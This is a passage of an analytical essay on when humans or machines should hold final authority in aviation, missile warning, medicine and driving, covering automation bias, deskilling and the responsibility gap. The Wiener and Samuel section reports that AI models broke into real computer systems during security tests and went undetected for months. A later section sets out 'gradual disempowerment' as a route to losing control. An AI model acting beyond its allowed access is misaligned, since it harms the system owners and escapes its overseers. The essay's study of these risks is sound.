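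People are worse at finding things that are rarely there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. If supervisors do the same, they will catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves, so the worked example's fixed catch rate of 60% is probably too high in the lower rows.

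Expertise only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. In a real clinic, radiologists might be more careful because a patient's health would depend on the answer, but they would also be busier.

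People may not notice the effect in themselves. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 randomised crossover study in which AI improved clinicians' diagnostic accuracy overall. Nearly half of the errors the clinicians made while using the AI were associated with it misleading them, yet in interviews they denied having been misled. Telling supervisors to be careful therefore does little good, because they already think they are.

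In that study, the researchers reported fewer errors when they suppressed the AI's advice in some situations. Another group studied how people read heart traces and recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one, so the reader still has to choose. Bainbridge thought operators would stop trusting a machine that was made to fail on purpose now and then, though that would be a more obvious remedy. More checking can also make performance worse. In one study that she cites, operators did worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

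Automation bias doesn't always make the overall result worse. A supervisor who accepts everything the machine does cancels none of its correct decisions, so the machine performs as well as it would alone. The danger is that designers and regulators will expect the supervisor to catch most errors, and so approve a machine that makes more of them than they would otherwise allow. The supervisor may then take the blame for errors that few people would have caught.

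A US safety committee has warned that overreliance on autopilot in light aircraft can contribute to fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). The pilots in these crashes usually have final authority over the autopilot until impact.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb. The 757's crew received a TCAS command to descend and followed it. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction and also descended. The two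 aircraft collided, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

TCAS units on two aircraft communicate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The Tupolev and the 757 collided because the 757's crew obeyed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller. They would probably have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, or if the Tupolev had descended as the controller asked and the 757 had stayed level.

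The crews had no common rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. According to Albright, in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, US regulations already required pilots to follow TCAS, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, did not address such disagreements. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators found ICAO's rules ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also strongly criticised the Swiss air traffic service, whose failures had allowed the aircraft to get so close.

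There had been warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people narrowly missed each other after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. By the summer of 2002, the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL was preparing a bulletin on such conflicts, but the collision happened before it came out. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described five events in which crews responded inadequately to TCAS and two in which an accurate response greatly improved safety. In the first event, a controller who was busy with another conflict gave an instruction opposite to the system's.

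The investigators recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS even when the controller says otherwise, and never manoeuvre against it. They reasoned that the system "provides only one procedure", which is to follow its advice. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight crews and operators, ICAO's rule now requires pilots to follow the advice unless something more dangerous threatens the aircraft, such as high ground or a stall.

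Crews have good reasons to follow TCAS over the controller in the last seconds. TCAS bases its advice directly on the two aircraft's positions and on the advice it has already given both crews, whereas a controller may be handling several other aircraft and may not know that TCAS has issued advice. The investigators also wanted the system to send its advice to the controller automatically. But part of the new rule's benefit comes from having a rule at all, because when several parties must coordinate, any clear order of authority can be safer than letting each party decide case by case.

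Changing the rule did not ensure that pilots followed it. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports a EUROCONTROL study of radar data from nine million flight hours, in which crews followed only 38% of TCAS instructions correctly. According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from controllers' and pilots' associations, aircraft manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the instruction, so many of these crews were probably slow or confused rather than defiant. However, 12 seconds can be a large part of the time available to avoid a collision.

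The rules give TCAS authority, but a pilot can still ignore it. A manufacturer can prevent this by connecting the system to the autopilot. The aviation news site 50 Sky Shades reports that Airbus has made some of its jets fly the avoiding manoeuvre automatically.

### Taking control from fighter pilots

The US Air Force went further with fighter jets. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

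By April 2022 the Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots saved in the F-16s, and each F-22 carries one, for a total of 16. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) still gave that count, so the true number may now be higher.

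Many of these pilots could not have saved themselves. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain, and a pilot who passes out is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. Other pilots become disoriented in cloud and think they are flying level while diving upside down. A warning doesn't help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented one may respond to it incorrectly.

The main design problem was deciding when Auto GCAS should take control. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it often sounds when the pilot is already about to pull up. An automatic system can wait longer, and Auto GCAS acts when 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground. Koltai, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that test pilots helped set this limit by flying towards terrain and rating their anxiety.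 The 15 test pilots in the study liked that the system did not activate needlessly, and said it did not act earlier than they would have.

This delay makes an override much more likely to help than harm. Fighter pilots are right about their flight path nearly all the time, so a machine that could cancel any of their decisions would have to be extremely accurate to help. But the system intervenes only when a pilot is still heading for the ground with 1.5 seconds left, and by then the pilot is almost certainly making a mistake.

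Pilots can still cancel an automatic recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, according to a list of aviation hazards by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. During a recovery they can pull up more sharply, but can't roll or turn. In an earlier test programme, pilots who insisted on final authority could override the system at any time. Testers then found that a wrong input lasting only 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The later design lets pilots cancel a recovery deliberately but makes it hard to disrupt one by accident.

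The evidence for the system is strong but incomplete. The count of lives saved leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, reported 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560, which is good enough for a system that saves most people who would otherwise have died.

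US Navy F/A-18s offer a rough comparison, because their equipment warned pilots when they risked hitting the ground but did not take control. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reported that the Navy has acknowledged an automatic system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over the past two decades. The Navy will now install one, according to a later Aviation Week article.

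MCAS, the software behind the two 737 MAX crashes, also took control from pilots. The crucial difference was that one faulty sensor could trigger it while the crew was flying correctly, so it did not act only when pilots were likely to be wrong.

Garmin's Autoland takes over a light aircraft if the pilot can't fly, chooses an airport and lands there. A passenger can also start it with a button. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counts one landing in a real emergency, when the system took over a twin-engine aircraft near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), the two pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they let it land because of cloud, ice and mountains. They had final authority and chose not to use it. One success is only weak evidence that the system is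 reliable.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

Supporters of human override often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre on 26 September 1983. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

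Petrov could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. He had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground-based radar had not confirmed the launches. He also knew the system was new, and did not fully trust it.

The odds also favoured him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack had a one in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, and that the satellites gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000. An alarm would then be about 100 times as likely to be false as real. Even a system that is right on 99.9% of days will usually be wrong when it reports something extremely rare. Auto GCAS, by contrast, takes over only in situations where the pilot is nearly always wrong.

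Petrov's case alone can't show that human judgment is generally better. People remember it because he was right, and another officer might have trusted the computer. Petrov later said he had been far from certain. His example is better evidence for an arrangement in which a person can stop an irreversible action but a machine can't start one alone. If he had wrongly dismissed the alarm, Soviet leaders would have lost some minutes of warning, whereas wrongly confirming it might have led them to start a nuclear war.

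Requiring a human and a machine to agree before a launch makes an accidental launch less likely. If the machine gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and an officer believes one false alarm in 50, both errors occur on one day in 50,000. Automation bias weakens this protection. If officers believed half of all false alarms, the figure would be one day in 2,000.

### Doctors and AI on test cases

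Medicine allows a more systematic comparison, because researchers can give the same cases to doctors, to an AI, and to doctors with an AI. The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that covered 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

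Adding the AI tended to improve people's results where people were better to begin with, but adding people tended to worsen the AI's results where the AI was better. This is what the override arithmetic predicts if people are poor at telling when the AI is right. It also resembles the older finding that college counsellors who saw a formula's forecast tended to do worse than the formula. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as they do in most safety-critical decisions, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains.

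A trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, also published in 2024, found something similar among doctors, who gained almost nothing from access to an AI model that did better than they did. The researchers gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4, then a leading model. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

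The doctors may not have rejected correct advice in every case where they did worse than GPT-4. The researchers had written careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while many of the doctors had little practice with it. In a second trial, published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors harder questions about how to manage patients. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but only about as high as GPT-4 alone, so there was still no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

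Both trials used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A better AI makes fewer errors for a doctor to correct, so the case for having doctors routinely override its answers on such tests is probably weaker now.

Test cases give the AI an important advantage, because somebody has already examined the patient, decided which facts matter and written them down. In a clinic the doctor has to do that, and may learn things that are never entered into the machine. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that classifies a patient as fit to go home and have physiotherapy there. The patient can't walk on level ground, and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more inside. A nurse who knows about the stairs should be able to overrule the algorithm, however good its average record is.

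### What happened to patients

Scoring higher on written cases doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. A doctor may reach the right diagnosis too late for treatment to help, or miss an illness that would have cleared up anyway. Janhonen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computer support improved both doctors' care and patients' outcomes. But that evidence covers many kinds of decision support, so it can't show how well the newest AI models would do.

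In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported results from 39,849 visits. Some clinicians had an AI that checked their work in the background and warned them about possible mistakes but could not change their decisions. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. When staff later contacted patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

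The size of the study explains part of this. Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may change how patients feel only slightly. OpenAI, which made the AI, had an interest in the result. Still, the study is good evidence that an AI can reduce mistakes without final authority if it interrupts only when it detects a problem. The clinicians formed their own judgment first, so they were less exposed to automation bias than someone who starts with the machine's answer.

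The Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening followed more than 100,000 women for longer. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software estimated each woman's risk, and one radiologist read the low-risk scans while two read the high-risk ones. Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings.

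Finding more cancers isn't clearly a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, since these include those that radiologists missed. In January 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The study showed that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, but could not show that it was better. It was also too early to measure deaths.

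In the MASAI trial, software set how much human attention each scan received and radiologists chose what to do about the scan, so neither routinely overruled the other. This arrangement uses the machine's speed without requiring a person to monitor it for rare errors, although a radiologist who knows that a scan was rated low-risk may still read it less carefully.

None of these studies tested an AI that treated patients alone or could overrule a doctor. The trials on written cases suggest that doctors often add little to an AI's answers, but the studies of patients can't yet show whether removing the doctor would be safe.

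### Matching authority to the task

Aviation, missile warning and medicine point to four features of a task that determine who should be able to overrule whom.

| Feature | Favours human override | Favours machine override | Favours neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes or longer | Seconds | Too little for a human decision at all |
| Independent information | The person knows something the machine can't detect | The machine detects something the person can't | Both rely on the same data |
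| Known blind spots | The machine fails in situations that people can recognise | The person fails in ways a machine can recognise, such as blacking out | Nobody can tell in advance when either will fail |
| Reversibility | The machine's action is irreversible and stopping it is safe | The person's action is irreversible and the machine's correction is brief | Stopping is as dangerous as continuing |

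Time to act comes first, because the other advantages are useless without it. A passenger may see a child whom a driverless car has missed, but if the child is one second away, a stop button won't help. If the road is flooded ten minutes ahead, though, the passenger could reasonably cancel the trip.

Often the best reason to keep a person involved is that they have independent information. A nurse who has spoken to the patient adds more than a second doctor who reads the same scan with help from the same AI. Designers can also create independence, for example by asking clinicians for their judgment before showing them the machine's. But the machine may later get information that only people have now. If hospital records start to include the stairs in a patient's home, for example, the nurse will have one less reason to overrule the algorithm.

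When designers know a machine's blind spots, they can vary its authority with the situation. A car could have final authority in clear weather on streets it has mapped, and refuse to drive in snow. This works only for blind spots that somebody has already found, and even those can be hard for the machine to recognise in time. Waymo's cars kept entering closed work zones after the company had identified the problem and tried to correct it.

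One way to keep mistakes reversible is to let the human and the machine each move a system towards safety but not away from it. An ignition interlock can keep a drunk driver from starting the car but can't start it alone, and a human officer should be able to stop a missile launch that a machine recommends. This approach fails when there is no safe state to return to, as when two aircraft are on a collision course. In such cases, everyone needs to know in advance whose instruction comes first.

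There are several reasons not to rely on a person to watch the road in a driverless car and take over in an emergency. The person has too little time to react, has roughly the same view as the car, and becomes less attentive over time. As the software improves, the person will override more correct decisions for every error they correct. A sufficiently safe car might therefore be safer without pedals, at least in the conditions it can handle.

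That would not remove the need for human authority over the fleet. People are much better placed to judge whether a machine should keep operating than to correct it in the middle of a decision. The regulators who grounded the 737 MAX did not have to react within seconds. They could compare two crashes, which no single crew could do, and the aircraft were safe once grounded.

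## Lost skills and dependence on the machine

Grounding a fleet is practical only while people can manage without it. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX, airlines had other aircraft and crews who could fly them. Without them, regulators would have had to choose between a faulty machine and no service. Deskilling, the loss of human ability when a machine does the task, can therefore make a machine harder to stop using.

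Loss of skill also affects the comparison between people and machines. The first step of the long-run argument assumes that people make deadly mistakes at a fairly steady rate. But people who practise less tend to get worse, so their error rate may depend on how much of the work the machine does. The invented figures below describe a task that a machine gradually takes over, perhaps because it is cheaper.

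| Errors per 10,000 decisions | Start | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Machine | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The machine never improves, and in year 20 it still makes 20% more errors than people did at the start. It breaks even with people in year 10 and makes 14% fewer errors than they do by year 20 only because they have become worse at the task.

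The right human benchmark depends on the decision. Someone deciding in year 20 whether to switch the machine off should use 70, the rate for the people who would take over. To judge whether the handover was a good idea, the benchmark should be the rate people would have had if they had kept practising. Researchers can estimate that rate only if they measure human performance early or if some people keep working without the machine.

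### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known study of deskilling in medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, but only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 AI-free examinations from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

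When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was about three points higher than their rate without AI in the same later months, but about three points lower than their rate before the AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, whether the AI helped depends on the benchmark. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this depends on whether the doctors working without AI in those trials had used it before.

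The study can't prove that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the later period, nearly twice as many as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou thinks other differences between the two groups probably remained. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which would be expected if chance had raised their earlier figures. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

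It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less focused when working without the AI.

A Norwegian trial supports that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. The confidence interval for the change from the first phase to the last makes a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted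 different growths.

Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. The last figure overstates what they learned, because the doctors who did most of the examinations in that phase were better than average from the start. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

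Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors they tested no longer had the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss may therefore be temporary. But if a machine fails without warning, the people who take over, like the Polish doctors, will have had no time to readjust.

There is little other evidence. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study at a single centre that found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI, although the research team included developers of the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concluded that research has not yet established how large or lasting such losses of skill are. All of these doctors also kept doing colonoscopies, with or without AI, whereas a machine that did the whole task would leave them far less practice.

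### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with heavy automation for decades. At three large airlines, they flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display switched off. Most could still control the aircraft well by hand.

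The 16 pilots did much worse at working out where they were and what was wrong. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted height. The researchers also made every airspeed reading false and disabled the system that would have identified the fault. Fifteen pilots then let the aircraft slow down or climb until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

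The researchers had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the results can't show how much skill the pilots had lost. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) provides better evidence that practice matters. In that study, 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies probably differ on hand-flying because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in service, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how closely pilots followed the ideal path.

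None of this shows that automation has made flying more dangerous. RASG-PA credits new cockpit technology with reducing the rate of fatal accidents, and cites Airbus figures for each generation of jet. Newer jets are also better in other ways, but any harm from pilots' lost skills has been too small to cancel the improvement.

### Skills nobody misses

Supporters of automation can argue that many lost skills don't matter. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, and nobody is less safe for it. A speaker quoted by The Hospitalist agreed that society has mostly benefited from machines that deskill people, but said that no earlier machine could deskill "our attention, our creativity, and our reason."

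Where a skill matters, people can practise it in a simulator. The review *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes novices who trained on a surgical simulator. Five months later they were slightly worse on the simulator but had kept their skill at operating on live pigs. Lost skill can also return quickly. One thesis cited by RASG-PA found that pilots regained up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of practice.

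Simulators work less well for failures nobody has thought to rehearse. In Casner's study, pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) cites a training specialist who argues that simulators are too forgiving and can't fully reproduce surprise, fatigue or real traffic.

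How much lost skill matters depends mostly on how often people have to take over. Suppose a machine makes 10 errors in 10,000 decisions, people who are in practice make 50, and people who are out of practice make 100. If people handle one decision in 100, their loss of skill raises the overall rate only from 10.4 errors to 10.9. If they handle one in ten, it rises from 14 to 19. Even the higher rates are far below the 50 errors that people in practice would make if they handled every decision.

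This calculation is too optimistic if the machine leaves people the hardest decisions, as Bainbridge warned, or if a shared failure makes everyone take over at once. It then matters how much time people have to recover. A hospital whose colonoscopy software breaks down can postpone appointments while its doctors readjust, but a pilot who loses all airspeed readings has to respond within seconds. Driving falls between the two. A driverless car that can stop safely doesn't need a passenger who can drive, but if a failure stopped every car during a wildfire, a town where nobody could drive would be much harder to evacuate.

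### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The supporters' reply depends on people noticing when a machine goes wrong. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, doubted that they would notice in time. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but thought this could take much longer than the machine took to act. Their criticism would then come too late, just as a driver who reacts slowly may hit a wall before the brakes take effect.

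Wiener worried most about machines that learn, because they could develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen. If the rules of a war game did not match what a country wanted, a machine trained on that game might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop.

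The computer scientist Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program had learned to beat him, replied to Wiener in the same journal that September. According to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting later on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel still described him as having an "obsession with the dangers of automation".

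Samuel's reply counts against the idea that machines will rebel, but Wiener's main point doesn't depend on rebellion. The sorcerer's apprentice gets into trouble because his broom does exactly what he told it to do. Boeing's MCAS software had no will of its own, and it was following its specification when it forced two aircraft into fatal dives.

Samuel's description also fits current AI less well than the programs of 1960, because developers now train models on examples and don't write most of the rules the models follow. The Claude models that broke into real computer systems during security tests were pursuing tasks that people had set, as Samuel would have expected. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of those cases, the kind of delay that worried Wiener.

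### Gradual disempowerment

Wiener described a machine that acts too fast for people to correct. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people could lose control slowly without any single machine going wrong. Companies and governments now have to give some weight to what people want, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did more of that work, they would have less reason to do so. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", even if each replacement seemed sensible at the time.

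This argument is about incentives, and nobody has measured the effect. Voters and owners might keep their power after their labour stopped mattering, as pensioners do today, and safety-critical decisions are only a small part of the economy. But the argument does reveal a weakness in judging each handover separately. A hospital, an airline and a power company could each show that its machine causes fewer deaths than its staff did, while no one asks whether the country could still function if people had to take over all three tasks again.

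Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that writers on this subject rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly achieve, and then achieve them reliably. In their account, this requires four things:

1. People can set goals and change them later.
2. They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it.
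3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The parts of the system pursue goals that are compatible with one another.

By this definition, giving up the steering wheel can increase a person's control. A blind passenger in a driverless taxi decides where to go and gets there. Chin and colleagues accept that people can lose control at a lower level, such as steering, and keep it at a higher one. They also argue that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if doctors could no longer tell whether a diagnostic AI was right, they would have lost the sensing part of the loop, even if the AI had no aims.

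The definition of loss of control is so broad that a power cut could count, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long occurred. But a power cut usually ends within hours, while a country that has lost a profession may need a generation to rebuild it.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

A mistake that people can undo does less harm, so they need less evidence before risking it. Suppose a country is 90% sure that a machine would save 100 lives a year, but there is a 10% chance that it has a flaw and would cause 500 extra deaths a year instead. The country would find out which is true after two years of use, even on a small scale. The table compares three policies over 30 years.

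| Policy | If the machine is good | If it is flawed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over permanently now | 3,000 saved | 15,000 lost | 1,200 saved |
| Hand over now but stay able to reverse it | 3,000 saved | 1,000 lost | 2,600 saved |
| Run a small trial for two years, then decide | 2,800 saved | Almost none lost | About 2,520 saved |

A permanent handover saves lives on average only if the country is more than 83% sure that the machine is good. If the country can reverse the decision after two years, being 25% sure is enough. Because the country could run a trial first, handing over control permanently at once is better only if it is about 99% sure.

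Reversibility therefore supports the case for early use as well as the case against it. In this example, a country that can reverse its decision does slightly better by starting now than by running a trial, because 200 more people die with the trial if the machine is good.

The example assumes that two years is long enough to discover the flaw. A shared failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year would almost certainly not appear in a two-year trial. The country would then learn little by waiting, and would need to keep the ability to reverse the decision for decades.

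Keeping that ability can cause extra errors. In the earlier example, the machine made 10 errors in 10,000 decisions and people in practice made 50. If people did 5% of the work to keep their skills, they would add two errors in every 10,000 decisions. Staying in practice would prevent only about half an error if people otherwise had to take over one decision in 100, and about five if they had to take over one in ten. So when a machine is reliable, practising on real work can cause more errors than it prevents, unless people practise on easy cases or the skill is also needed for a rare disaster.

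Aviation regulators face this trade-off. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU aviation regulator EASA, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights where feasible. But it tells them to take account of weather, traffic, workload and the crew's experience, and to monitor how much accuracy suffers. Halldale reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying anyway because they fear that the airline's monitoring system will flag their deviations. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that doctors should also do a minimum amount of work without AI, but patients might reasonably prefer to be treated when the doctor is using it.

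The cost of keeping people trained becomes harder to justify the longer a machine works well. After 20 years without a serious failure, a hospital or airline that is short of money has an obvious reason to cut the training. With driving, the burden would also fall on individuals. A country that wanted a reserve of human drivers in 2060 would have to persuade teenagers to learn a skill they might never use, and let them practise on roads where machines would be safer.

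## Objections that do not depend on the number of deaths

Shared failures, poor supervision and lost skills count against machines because they could cause more deaths. Some critics would object even to a machine that was certain to reduce deaths. They may think that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the people it killed, or that a machine should never decide whom to harm. Others point out that the people it endangers never agreed to the risk. These critics all object to the last step of the long-run argument, that control should pass to machines.

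### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when a machine harms someone and no person can fairly be blamed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. If an ordinary machine behaves as its operating manual describes, the operator is responsible because they could have predicted the result; otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible.

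A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement, because neither party can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns that galloping uses less battery power than walking, and injures a child while galloping around the flat. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop and the parents had no reason to expect it. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the responsibility gap.

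Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew the stricter conclusion that using autonomous weapons in war would be unethical, because respect for an enemy requires that someone be responsible for killing them. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, and may have warned the army that it might choose wrong targets. The officer who sent it did not choose this target, so the army could decide to blame the officer, but that would be unfair. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear the blame themselves.

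The comparison with child soldiers seems to work against Sparrow. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, point out that adults who arm children are responsible for what the children do, because it is negligent to give someone a dangerous task they aren't competent to do. The same applies to a general who sends out a weapon that can't reliably recognise a surrender.

Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap would remain. If engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and it collapses after rain expected once in 300 years, nobody is to blame. A company that sells a malaria drug may owe compensation to the few patients who hallucinate, even though it did nothing wrong by selling it. A driverless car that meets a proper standard will still kill people occasionally, and some of those deaths will be nobody's fault, which people already accept with bridges and drugs.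 But the comparison holds only if a regulator sets the standard, and often only figures for a whole fleet can show whether the cars meet it.

Other philosophers have tried to close the responsibility gap completely. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke divides responsibility along the military chain of command. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Victims would then have someone to hold to account, but agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, just as paying a friend's fine doesn't make a person guilty of the friend's offence.

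*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. The paper argues that if the machine carries out choices people built into it, those people share responsibility as members of any large organisation do. Otherwise, the machine is an agent that can answer for itself. Sparrow could reply that children make real decisions without being fully responsible for them.

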